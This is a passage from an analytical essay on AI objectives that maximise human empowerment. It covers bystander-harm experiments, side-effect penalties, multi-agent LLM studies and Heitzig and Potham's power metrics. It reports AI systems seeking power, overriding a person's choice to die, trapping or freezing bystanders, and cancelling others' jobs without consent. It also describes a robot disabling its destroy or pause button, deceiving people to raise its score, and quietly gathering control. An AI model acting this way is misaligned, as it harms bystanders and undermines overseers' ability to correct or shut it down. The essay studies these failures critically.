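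Cannell's post partly answers the box example. Some string of characters would give any of us billions of dollars in cryptocurrency if we typed it now, so Cannell concludes that a good measure should count only outcomes that a person could realistically work out how to reach. This would exclude the box, but not other unwelcome conclusions. Cannell accepts that the AI might want people to move their minds into computers and reduce the biological population, and regards this as continuing an existing trend, but many people would see it as a reason to reject the objective.

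The proposal also makes it hard to check whether someone has built an altruistic AI or a selfish one. Cannell expects an altruistic AI to begin by increasing its own power, just as a selfish one would, because it could do more for people later. The robot with the battery is a much smaller example of the same behaviour. Cannell acknowledges that people could not distinguish the two systems by what they say or do, and suggests testing them in sealed simulations and examining their internal workings.

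Cannell argues that an AI's willingness to accept correction matters only if its objective is wrong, and that an AI that truly maximised people's empowerment would give them power over itself anyway. The commenter JenniferRM tested this with the hypothetical case of a person who decides to die after five hundred good years. Cannell agreed that the AI would oppose the decision and thought it right to do so, because most people who want to die would rather have their suffering relieved. Another commenter replied that several countries allow euthanasia. Whoever is right, the person would not have power over the AI in this decision, because the AI was built to prevent it.

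## Harm to people the objective leaves out

An assistant that manages one person's calendar can do its job well by reserving the best meeting rooms every week, leaving none of them for the rest of the team. The colleagues are bystanders, people who share the environment but are left out of the assistant's objective. Yang, Cakmak, Zhang and Kleiman-Weiner give this example in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (first posted November 2025, since revised). They trained assistants to widen one person's options and measured the effect on someone else's.

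### Measuring a bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues measure each person's effective empowerment, which is how much the person's actions affect what happens later, given how everyone actually behaves. Let $E_i^H(s;\pi_A)$ be person $i$'s effective empowerment over the next $H$ steps from state $s$, when the assistant follows policy $\pi_A$. The person's discounted total is then

$$J_i(\pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[E_i^H(S_0;\pi_A) + \gamma E_i^H(S_1;\pi_A) + \gamma^2 E_i^H(S_2;\pi_A) + \cdots\right]$$

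The assistant maximises $J_U$, the user's total. To see what this does to the bystander, Yang and colleagues imagine a reference assistant with policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the same place, with the same two people. Bystander disempowerment is the difference between the bystander's two totals:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive.

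Whether an assistant has harmed a bystander depends on what its behaviour is compared with. Suppose that boxes pen the bystander in from the start and the assistant never touches them. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, it has done no harm. But an assistant that acted at random would sometimes let the bystander out by moving a box, so the bystander is worse off by that comparison. Yang and colleagues used a random assistant as the reference, so some failures to help count as harm.

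### How small trade-offs add up

An assistant can disempower a bystander without aiming to, if the actions that help the user tend to cost the bystander something. Yang and colleagues state this as a theorem. They call an action a local trade-off if, compared with leaving matters to the reference assistant, it raises the user's future total by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, both greater than zero. Let $\eta$ be how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions than the reference does, added up over all steps with the usual discount weights. Let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does. Then

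$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_B > 0$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights add up to 100. If the assistant makes local trade-offs in 10% of its steps and the reference never does, $\eta$ is 10. If the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits from each trade-off, the losses total at least 2 bits, and the bystander is worse off overall unless the assistant's other actions could give back that much.

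This result follows almost directly from the theorem's assumption that the losses exceed the gains, and the theorem does not show how often they will. Adding up the losses can also count the same harm several times, because a box in a doorway lowers the value of the action that put it there and of every later action that leaves it there. The argument is safer if each loss covers only the effect of a single action, with the reference assistant taking over straight afterwards.

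### Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid to find out how often bystanders lose out. It is a set of five-by-five grid worlds with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. An assistant that maximises empowerment does not see either person's goal. In these tests, the assistant looked three steps ahead.

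Yang and colleagues tested four assistants with different powers. Two stood on the grid and could move only the boxes next to them. The other two acted from outside the grid and could move any box, and one of these could also freeze the bystander for a few steps. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each set of powers. For comparison, they trained assistants that used goal inference. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than under the random reference.

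| Assistant's powers | Maximises the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| On the grid, moves nearby boxes (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Off the grid, moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Off the grid, moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The program that generated the layouts started the user in a spot with few ways out, put boxes next to them, and kept the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The user began in need of help and the bystander had something to lose, so these rates do not estimate how often assistants would harm bystanders elsewhere. The comparison between objectives is more informative. For the assistants on the grid, the two objectives differ by only five or six layouts in a hundred, which could well be chance. For the assistants with more power, the gap is far too large to be chance.

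The assistant on the grid harmed the bystander in four ways. Sometimes it stood on the bystander's goal. Sometimes it moved a box out of the user's way and into a gap the bystander needed, which created a bottleneck. In some layouts it left the bystander trapped, and in others it froze them.

In the first version of the paper, the assistant pushed a box to one side and shut the bystander in a narrow hallway. This bottleneck did not help the user, who would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside. The assistant could have pulled the box back later, but it never did, because nothing in its objective depended on the hallway.

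### Why the empowerment assistant seldom froze anyone

Adding the power to freeze raised the harm rate under goal inference from 58% to 96%, but left the rate under empowerment maximisation about where it was. The empowerment assistant seldom froze anyone, and the reason lies in how it calculated the user's options:

1. It took one of the user's possible actions and imagined the result while everyone else moved at random.
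2. For the remaining two steps, it imagined everyone moving at random, including the user and the assistant itself.
3. It recorded the cell where the user ended up.
4. It repeated this many times for each action, and calculated the mutual information between the user's first action and their final cell.

This calculation assumes that the bystander wanders aimlessly. Such a bystander is unlikely to block the one cell that matters within three steps, so freezing them adds almost nothing to the user's score. The real bystanders, however, walked towards their goals. An assistant rewarded when the user reaches a goal learns from what bystanders actually do, and it can benefit from freezing one who is heading for the same corridor as the user.

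The low rate therefore depends partly on inaccurate predictions of how other people behave. An empowerment assistant that predicted the bystander's route correctly would have more reason to freeze them. Even when the calculation treats bystanders as moving at random, the objective does not rule out freezing them. In a layout that Yang and colleagues designed by hand for the first version, an empowerment assistant learned to freeze the bystander increasingly often during training, and the user's empowerment rose as it did so.

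The short horizon probably helped too. On a large open board, a person who chose all three steps would have 4.64 bits of empowerment, like the Frisbee players in open space. The assistant's method gives them only 0.71 bits because it lets them choose just the first step. A bystander about to block a doorway four cells away doesn't affect that score, so the assistant has no reason to stop them, though it might with a longer horizon.

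Using a random assistant as the reference may also understate the harm, though Yang and colleagues do not discuss this. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so. If one in ten of its actions were a freeze lasting four steps, the bystander would spend about a third of the time frozen, with no empowerment. A trained assistant that never froze anyone could then cut the bystander's options by almost a third in other ways and still count as harmless. The 27% rate might be higher if the reference were an assistant that does nothing.

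### Giving the bystander equal weight

An obvious remedy is to add the bystander to the objective, so that the assistant maximises $J_U + J_B$. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 variations of one layout with a hallway. They kept the walls, boxes and starting positions the same, and moved the goals and a key that each person had to fetch first. An assistant whose objective included only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of the variations. In the other four, a goal was in the hallway, and the assistant couldn't push the box across to block it.

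The equal-weight assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. Compared with the assistant that counted only the user, it also significantly raised the bystander's reward, which reflects how often they reached their goal, and significantly lowered the user's.

The split of 52% and 48% is less reliable than it looks. Yang and colleagues sorted the layouts by whether the bystander's empowerment had gone up and then tested each group for a significant change, so the first group was likely to show one. An appendix to the first version also reverses the counts, with gains in 51 layouts and no gain in 55. It puts the first group's average gain over the level with a random assistant at only about 2%. The comparison across all the layouts is better evidence. It found that the bystander had significantly more empowerment with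 the equal-weight assistant than with the one that ignored them. The remedy seems to prevent most of the harm, at least in this hallway.

Equal weights leave the user worse off partly because, besides discouraging harm to the bystander, they reward the assistant for helping the bystander whenever that adds more to the total than helping the user would. The table below illustrates the difference with invented numbers, in bits. Its last column subtracts the bystander's losses from the user's score but ignores the bystander's gains.

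| What the assistant does | User | Bystander | Equal weights | Bystander's losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the box into the hallway | +2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steps aside | +1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Works to give the bystander more room | +0.5 | +1.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

An assistant that counts only the user pushes the box. One that weights the user and the bystander equally neglects the user and works for the bystander. One that counts only the bystander's losses steps aside, with almost no loss to the user.

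Yang and colleagues did not test this last rule, but Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, had already proposed a reward of this kind. Their agent first finishes its own task, and other agents then act in whatever state it leaves behind. Let $V(s)$ be how well another agent can expect to do from state $s$, let $s_0$ be the initial state and $s'$ the state at the end of the task. At that point the first agent receives an extra reward of

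$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\min\left(V(s'),V(s_0)\right)$$

where $P(V)$ is the probability it gives to each possible $V$, and the "caring coefficient" $\alpha_2$ sets how much the others count. Because of the minimum, the agent loses reward by leaving the others worse off than at the start but gains none by leaving them better off. In another version, the extra reward depends on whichever agent would be worst off. In a third, the others act at the same time, so a considerate agent that has finished with a shared tool has a reason to put it back in the shed.

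These rewards require some idea of what the others want, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. Adding up people's empowerment avoids that problem, but the assistant still has to know what each bystander can do, and Yang and colleagues doubt this is realistic with many bystanders. They also leave open whose interests an assistant should serve.

### Penalties for side effects

For years before this work, researchers had been trying to stop AI systems from doing incidental damage, usually to objects. In a standard example, a robot knocks over a vase because the vase is on the shortest path and the robot's objective doesn't penalise breaking it. A designer who cannot list everything worth protecting can instead penalise the robot for removing future options.

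*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines how easily an agent in state $\tilde{s}$ can get to state $s$ as

$$R(\tilde{s};s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(\tilde{s};s)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi$ is the number of steps it takes under policy $\pi$ and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state three steps away scores 0.73. If a box forces a detour of four more steps, the score falls to 0.48, and if no route is left, it falls to 0. The agent pays a penalty for the average fall across all states, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. A robot that breaks the vase loses every state with an intact vase for good, so the penalty is large.

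That formula considers only the agent's own policies. If an assistant traps a bystander in a hallway with a box that only the assistant can move, and it can pull the box back later, the penalty is small because the assistant can still bring about nearly every state it could before. If the assistant can only push the box, it may be unable to undo this, and the penalty would then be larger.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2020, considers goals instead of states. It penalises the agent for actions that make it more or less able to pursue a set of other goals. This discourages the agent from seizing resources as well as from breaking things. But the penalty still measures the agent's own abilities, and freezing a bystander for a few steps may not change those unless the designer included a goal that depends on the bystander.

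*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) comes closer to the reason side effects matter, which is that people may later want something else done in the same place. It proposes rewarding an agent for staying able to carry out possible future tasks. This works better than simply rewarding reversibility when the present task requires an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. But the reward still counts only what the agent itself can do, so a robot could leave a kitchen ready for its own next job while the owner is locked out. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues criticised all three methods for this, so they rewarded their agent for other agents' prospects instead.

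Yang and colleagues argue that effective empowerment also detects a subtler loss. An escort might take a visitor to one of four rooms each day but ignore where the visitor asks to go. The visitor would still get to every room, so a list of the places they reach would not change. But their requests would not affect where they go, so the visitor would have no effective empowerment.

Their definition captures this, but their experiments do not test it. The estimate described above assumes that the assistant moves at random, whatever it has learned to do. If an assistant followed the bystander around and undid each of their moves, the estimate would reflect only the resulting positions of the boxes and people. The published rates therefore mainly measure how confined the bystanders were, which a reachability measure could also capture if calculated for the bystander instead of the assistant.

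A measure of bystander empowerment also overlooks some things the older penalties catch. In Disempower-Grid the sensor covers only a person's own position, so smashing the bystander's vase would carry no penalty. Taking away the one option the bystander cares about counts the same as taking away any other. Designers could reasonably use both kinds of penalty together.

### People with their own assistants

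When everyone has an assistant, each person is a bystander to other people's assistants. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this with language models in *Worse Together*. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers each asked an agent to run a queue of jobs overnight, but their shared budget was too small for all the jobs. Either each researcher had their own agent, and the agents could message each other, or a single coordinator served everyone.

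The coordinator did much better. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the value of the best possible plan, while separate agents achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Agents from the GPT and Qwen families stopped other people's jobs without asking or warning them, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. (The researchers did this work in an Anthropic programme, and Sonnet 5 judged whether there had been consent.)

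The group usually scored higher in runs with these takeovers than in runs of the same scenario without them. A designer who looked only at the group's total would therefore see an improvement, even though someone's jobs had been cancelled.

Most of the shortfall, however, did not come from agents harming one another. In larger teams, fewer agents acted at all. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents can also fail by being too considerate, as in a second environment where patients' agents had to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic by moving someone's routine appointment and rebooking it. When Opus 5 agents failed, they had usually accepted a later day for their own patient instead. Clearer instructions about booking raised their success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

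Paliskara and colleagues did not give their agents an option-maximising objective, so their results do not show how often agents with such an objective would disempower bystanders. Different models treated the same bystanders very differently, which suggests that instructions and training matter as much as whose request an agent receives.

### Disempowerment in real use

An assistant can harm bystanders who do not use it or even know about it. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one user but came to involve other people. Some assistants revealed one person's stored information to another who shared the account. Some drew sensitive conclusions about people who had never used them, or mistook a remark by someone else in the room for the user's instruction. The review does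 not show how often these problems occur, because Chen and colleagues included only studies that identified a risk and excluded 65 others at the last stage for lacking a clear one.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement of disempowerment in real use, and it concerns the users themselves. It used language models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. This definition concerns what happens to people rather than what they are able to do. For example, it counts someone as disempowered if they send a message that Claude wrote and then regret it because it did not sound like them. Their empowerment, measured as mutual information, need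 not have changed, since they could have written something else.

Severe cases were rare. In 0.076% of conversations, there was a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. That would be 76,000 conversations a day if there were a hundred million in total. There were signs that this distortion had happened in 0.048% of conversations, and that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because users who regret something later may never return to say so. The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

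Users gave more approval than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment, so an assistant that learns from users' approval may learn to disempower them. In conversations that users submitted as feedback, the risk also seemed to increase between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant had changed or a different mix of people had sent feedback.

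Other people appear throughout the study, but only as subjects of users' conversations with Claude. The beliefs Claude most often risked distorting were about what someone else was thinking or feeling. The moral judgements users most often handed over to Claude were about people in their lives, and Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. Some users who came to believe in conspiracies ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators.

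Sharma and colleagues did not measure how much this harmed the people on the receiving end. They also excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, on the reasonable ground that an assistant should not empower such a user. But bystanders are most at risk in those conversations if the assistant does what its user wants.

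## Weighing the options of many people

An assistant whose objective covers several people has to compare one person's options with another's. Yang and colleagues summed everyone's options with equal weight, which takes no account of who already has the most. An assistant that maximised this sum would take 2 bits from someone who had only 2 to give 3 to someone who had 20. Economists have also studied, since the 1980s, whether extra options make a person better off at all.

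### Counting options

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines Jill, a graduate who would most like to be a civil engineer. She might choose that job from a wide range, or it might be the only one open to her. Economists usually judge a choice by its outcome, which makes the two situations equally good. In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) separates the value of freedom in itself from its value as a means to other things. On that view, the usual method may miss the value of having other jobs to choose from.

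Pattanaik and Xu (1990) tried to measure freedom for its own sake. They assumed three things about menus of options:

1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing it from both, does not change which of them offers more freedom.

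Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one ranking meets all three conditions, and it ranks menus by their number of options, a rule they call "naive". The proof is short. Tea alone and coffee alone offer the same freedom, and they still do if both menus also include water. Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that all menus of the same size offer equal freedom. Tea and coffee together offer more freedom than tea alone, and they still do after both menus gain the same further options, so adding an option always increases freedom.

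Foster weakened the conditions to see which of them leads to ranking menus by their number of options. If an extra option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, only one more ranking becomes possible, in which all menus are equal. If the third condition also no longer covers removing options, a ranking may treat all menus above a certain size as equal, so that seven options and seventy could offer the same freedom. But as long as all menus with a single option rank equally, the quality of the options cannot affect the ranking.

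### Which options are worth having

That first condition treats a dream job and forced labour as equally free when either is the only option. Under the counting rule, a choice among three ways of losing one's home offers more freedom than one good home. Sen objects that freedom depends on the value of the options. He defines a person's capabilities as their real freedom to do and be things that they value and have reason to value. Someone could reply that Pattanaik and Xu set out to measure freedom, not welfare, but an assistant that maximises the count could still leave a person worse off.

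If the person's preferences are known and fixed, only their best option matters. A goal-inference assistant evaluates options this way once it is sure of the goal. Foster also describes an intermediate position, for someone who might turn out to have any of several preferences. One menu then offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every one of those preferences. An extra option helps only if the person might reasonably come to prefer it to the rest, so a third way of losing one's home adds nothing. When the possible preferences differ widely, the person needs a varied menu.

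This rule cannot rank every pair of menus. In 1995, the economist Kenneth Arrow made all menus comparable by giving each possible preference a probability and averaging the value of the best option on each menu, much as POWER averages over goals. If every order of preference is equally likely, the ranking can again depend only on the number of options. For example, if five options are worth from 1 to 5 points in a random order, the best of one is worth 3 points on average, the best of two is worth 4 and the best of three is worth 4.5. Each added option raises the average, but by less than the one before.

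Others would count the differences between options instead of the options themselves. Foster mentions an approach by Klemisch-Ahlert that looks at the options' characteristics, so two buses of different colours need not count as two ways to travel. Someone still has to decide which characteristics matter, just as someone has to choose the sensor when measuring empowerment.

More options help when a person might want them and the effort of choosing does not outweigh the benefit. Channel capacity does not account for either condition.

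### Individual power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham try to include them in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, posted in August 2026. Their robot has a list of goals that people might have and a model of how each person would behave given each goal. It doesn't know anyone's actual goal or try to guess it.

A goal $g$ is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is at home. The person's goal-attainment capability in state $s$ is

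$$C_h^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if the world ends at } s \text{ without } g \\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_h^g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor for person $h$ and $s'$ is the next state. The average assumes that the person pursues $g$, that other people behave as they would on average over their own possible goals, and that the robot follows its policy. Capability is therefore a discounted probability of success, much like the reachability score in the penalty for side effects.

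This formula is based on six conditions, or axioms. Among other things, capability must depend only on how probable different futures are, be zero when the goal is out of reach, equal 1 only after the person has attained the goal, and depend on the capabilities in the next state. Many formulas meet these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham admit that they chose the easiest one.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all possible goals into one number of bits:

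$$I_h(s) = \log_2\sum_g C_h^g(s)^\zeta$$

Here the axioms determine almost everything:

- All goals count alike, the contribution of one does not depend on the others, and unreachable goals contribute nothing. Power must then depend on a sum with one term for each goal.
- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power, so a certainty must be worth more than two even chances.
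- Delaying every goal equally does not change which of two situations gives more power. This leaves only $C^\zeta$, with $\zeta$ greater than 1.
- Power over two unrelated situations adds up, which requires the logarithm.

The reliability preference, $\zeta$, sets how much the measure favours certain outcomes over uncertain ones. With $\zeta = 2$, the value the paper recommends, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 1 bit, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, scores $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits.

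The rule that all goals count equally plays the same role here as Pattanaik and Xu's rule about single options, so Sen's objection still applies unless the designer excludes worthless goals or gives them less weight.

### Individual power and channel capacity

The table compares the two measures for the doors and buttons used earlier. Each room or cell counts as one goal, but the person's current state is excluded. The values are in bits, with $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting.

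| Situation | Channel capacity | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Four reliable doors | 2 | 2 |
| Eight reliable doors, four rooms | 2 | 2 |
| Four doors that each work half the time | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Random room, four buttons | 0 | −2 |
| Four reliable doors, a person who picks the right one 71% of the time | 2 | 1.02 |

A person with no control over four equally likely outcomes has −2 bits of power, while a person with full control has 2 bits. This symmetry is one of the paper's arguments for setting $\zeta$ to 2. It disappears if the sum includes the person's current state, as the general definition requires. That state always counts as an attained goal, so individual power can't fall below zero.

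The last row matters more for an assistant. Channel capacity is calculated as if people make the best possible use of their actions, while individual power falls when they make mistakes. The paper proves that individual power with $\zeta = 1$ is never less than channel capacity for a fully rational person making a single choice, but this guarantee does not hold for people who make mistakes.

The gap is larger when people can control things they don't care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can connect a person to either of two control panels for three steps. One panel has seven switches that affect nothing the person could want. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits of channel capacity. The other panel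 lets them attain any of four goals with certainty, but its capacity is only 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised channel capacity would therefore connect the person to the panel that is useless to them.

Channel capacity is also the same for a working panel and one whose two buttons have swapped functions. Someone who doesn't know about the swap never gets what they want, so their goal-attainment capability falls to zero. Salge and Polani's robot that always went the wrong way when someone pointed had the same fault.

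To test how much this matters without such contrived panels, Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. The two measures ranked the states similarly but far from identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. Individual power, unlike effective empowerment, also stays high for the person who sits down to work in the room with one exit, because it depends on what they could attain if they wanted to.

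### Combining people's power

For a group of people, Heitzig and Potham define the present aggregate power as

$$P(s) = -\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The inequality parameter, $\xi$, is positive, and a higher value gives more protection to people with little power. The table shows the result for two people when $\xi = 1$.

| Person A, bits | Person B, bits | Sum | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|---|
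| 4 | 0 | 4 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | just below 0 |

The first three splits have the same sum, but the aggregate rises as they become more equal. For the (4, 0) split, the terms are $2^{-4} = 0.0625$ and $2^0 = 1$, so the aggregate is $-\log_2 1.0625 \approx -0.09$. For (2, 2), both terms are 0.25, so the aggregate is $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$. A person with no power contributes 1 to the sum of the terms, so the aggregate cannot rise above zero however much the other person gains.

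Several axioms lead to this formula. Everyone counts alike, more power for anyone is an improvement, and nobody's contribution depends on how much power others have. Adding an all-powerful person does not change the aggregate, because the aim is to prevent disempowerment. As before, delaying everyone's goals equally does not change the ranking. These conditions still allow formulas that favour the powerful, so the paper adds an inequality rule that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, without reversing their order, raises the aggregate. A rule that some losses to one person cannot be made up by any gain to another would work equally well. The logarithm again comes from requiring that one person's power over unrelated situations add up.

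### A person's last bit of choice

A corollary in the same paper covers the case where everyone has 1 bit, meaning a single choice between two goals. If $k$ is at most $2^\xi - 1$, no gain to $k$ other people can make up for taking one person from 1 bit to 0.

With $\xi = 1$, this protects a person against gains to only one other. If three people have 1 bit each, their terms add up to 1.5. When taking the first person's last choice, which leaves that person with 0 bits, would give the other two more than 2 bits each, the total falls below 1.5 and the robot takes it. With $\xi = 10$, the protection holds against gains to up to 1,023 others.

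One objection is that the formula protects the worst off almost regardless of how much everyone else loses. This objection holds when the others are well off. Suppose that one person has 0 bits and a million people have 30 bits each. With $\xi = 1$, the robot would take 3 bits from each of the million, removing seven eighths of the goals they could attain, to give the one person a hundredth of a bit. The paper acknowledges that such axioms may seem extreme and appeals to minimal individual rights, which nobody may trade away.

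One can defend this particular trade because the million people could still attain about 134 million goals each and might not notice the loss. But this defence assumes that long lists of goals include many that nobody wants. If the lost goals included having children or practising a religion, measuring the loss in bits would badly understate it. The example with two others also shows that, when everybody has very little, the formula with $\xi = 1$ protects the worst off less than its reputation suggests.

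### Time, uncertainty and soft maximisation

The robot also has to compare the present with the future and certain outcomes with gambles. Long-term aggregate power, $L$, does both:

$$D = \sum_{k \geq 0} \gamma_r^k \, 2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})} \qquad\qquad L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[D^\rho\right]$$

The sum $D$ covers present and future moments, weighted by the robot's discount factor $\gamma_r$, and is larger when people have less power. The average covers everything that might happen. A higher $\eta$ favours steady power over fluctuating power, and a higher $\rho$ favours certainty.

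The axioms for time include the conditions that a shared past does not affect how two futures compare, and that having power earlier is better than having it later. The axioms for uncertainty require that only the probabilities of different futures matter and that each possible future contributes separately. Both sets also repeat the conditions on delay and on unrelated situations. Each set allows three families of formula, including a plain average. Heitzig and Potham choose the families that penalise swings over time and uncertainty, which are value judgements that the axioms permit but do not require. With $\eta = \rho = 1$ and a single moment, an even chance of 4 bits or 0 bits is worth as much as a guaranteed 0.91 bits.

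Every moment adds a positive term to the sum, which lowers $L$. If the robot's model of the world stopped when humanity died out, an early end would score better than a long future. A designer therefore has to represent extinction as a lasting state in which people have no power, like the absorbing state that represents an agent's death.

The robot then chooses each action $a$ with a probability that depends on the long-term power it leads to:

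$$\pi_r(a|s) \propto \left(\mathbb{E}\left[2^{-L(s')}\,|\,s,a\right]\right)^{-\beta_r}$$

Under soft maximisation, an action that leads to 1 more bit than another is $2^{\beta_r}$ times as likely, or 32 times when $\beta_r = 5$. The robot maximises softly because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that pushed the measure to the limit might damage them. The drawback is that the robot sometimes takes actions that it rates as very bad. With $\beta_r = 1$, an action that leads to 10 fewer bits than a harmless one is about a thousand times less likely, so a robot that chose between the two every minute would take the worse one about once every 17 hours.

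### Menus, confirmation and commitments

The paper works out what such a robot would do in several small situations. In one of them, it chooses how many options to offer a person, each leading to a different goal. The person is Boltzmann-rational with a rationality of $\beta_h$, so a longer menu makes them more likely to pick the wrong thing. The best number of options is approximately

$$k^* \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

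With $\beta_h = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, the robot offers the person about six options. The person gets what they want 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of individual power. With a hundred options, they would succeed 7% of the time and their individual power would be −1.05 bits, although their channel capacity would be 6.6 bits.

The robot may also ask people to confirm their orders. Suppose that someone gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether ordering or confirming, and that $\gamma_h = 0.99$. Their capability to get the task they want is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so the robot asks once. With a less patient person ($\gamma_h = 0.9$), it obeys immediately. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the robot asked twice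 in the same case because the formula did not discount the final round of questions. The robot's willingness to check seems robust, but the number of questions depends on details of the formula.

People can plan better if they know how a robot will react, so the robot has a reason to make binding commitments. The 2025 version gives an example with two buttons and two possible tasks. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a rational person can get either task and has 1 bit. If it leaves them unlabelled and responds to presses according to a secret plan, the person can only press at random and has −1 bit. If it carries out one of the tasks without offering a choice, the person has 0 bits. The robot therefore prefers labelled buttons, but it would choose a task itself before offering the person buttons they can't understand.

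By similar reasoning, the robot should drive on the same side of the road as everyone else. It should also divide money equally between two people, unless power rises very steeply with wealth.

### Pausing and destruction

Another example gives the robot a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. The person can attain $y$ goals while the robot is working and only $x$ without it. Each enabled button adds a little to the person's power, because they might want to pause or destroy the robot. But the robot cannot help while it is paused, or ever again once it is destroyed. Heitzig and Potham find that in most cases the robot leaves the pause button enabled and disables the destroy button.

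With $y = 100$, $x = 90$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot allows pausing as long as it expects to spend less than about one step in eleven paused. The paper's formulas imply a lower limit when the robot is more useful. If the person could attain only 50 goals without it, the robot would disable the button if it expected to spend more than about one step in a hundred paused.

The robot is stricter about allowing its own destruction. In the case with 90 and 100 goals, if it expects to spend 1% of its time paused, it enables the destroy button only when the chance that the person will press it is below about 0.08% per step.

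The calculation uses the robot's own estimates of $x$ and $y$. People are most likely to want to destroy a robot that is doing harm, and such a robot may well overestimate how much it helps. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests building into the robot's model a small chance at every step that it will break down or become corrupted and start working against people. That would discourage it from making people depend on it, and might give it a reason to leave the destroy button on, but nobody has worked through the button example with this change.

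### Deception, hidden power and withheld choices

The two versions of the paper list several incentives as possibly undesirable, including shutdown and misleading people about each other. In the 2025 version, two people each decide whether to cooperate. The table gives each person's chance of attaining their goal.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A 75%, B 75% | A 33%, B 100% |
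| A defects | A 100%, B 33% | A 17%, B 17% |

If both people have correct beliefs about each other, one defects and the other cooperates. If the robot convinces each of them that the other will defect, both cooperate, because each expects a 33% chance of success from cooperating and 17% from defecting. Each then succeeds 75% of the time. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, the deception raises aggregate power by about 1.5 bits.

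Both people might thank the robot afterwards, but it could use the same method wherever false beliefs lead to higher scores. The measure counts only what people can attain, so being right about one's neighbours matters only as a means to that. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and how they really behave. Someone would again have to judge how much weight to give it, since a small penalty would not outweigh 1.5 bits.

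The robot may also gain power without seeking it. Suppose it opens a series of boxes, each with ten switches that control separate parts of the world. In each box, people can read the labels on four switches, but only the robot can read the other six. It hands the four to a person and moves on, because handing over the others would take time and help nobody. After ten boxes, the person controls 40 switches and the robot controls 60. The 2025 version compares this to a robot doing research whose results only it can fully understand.

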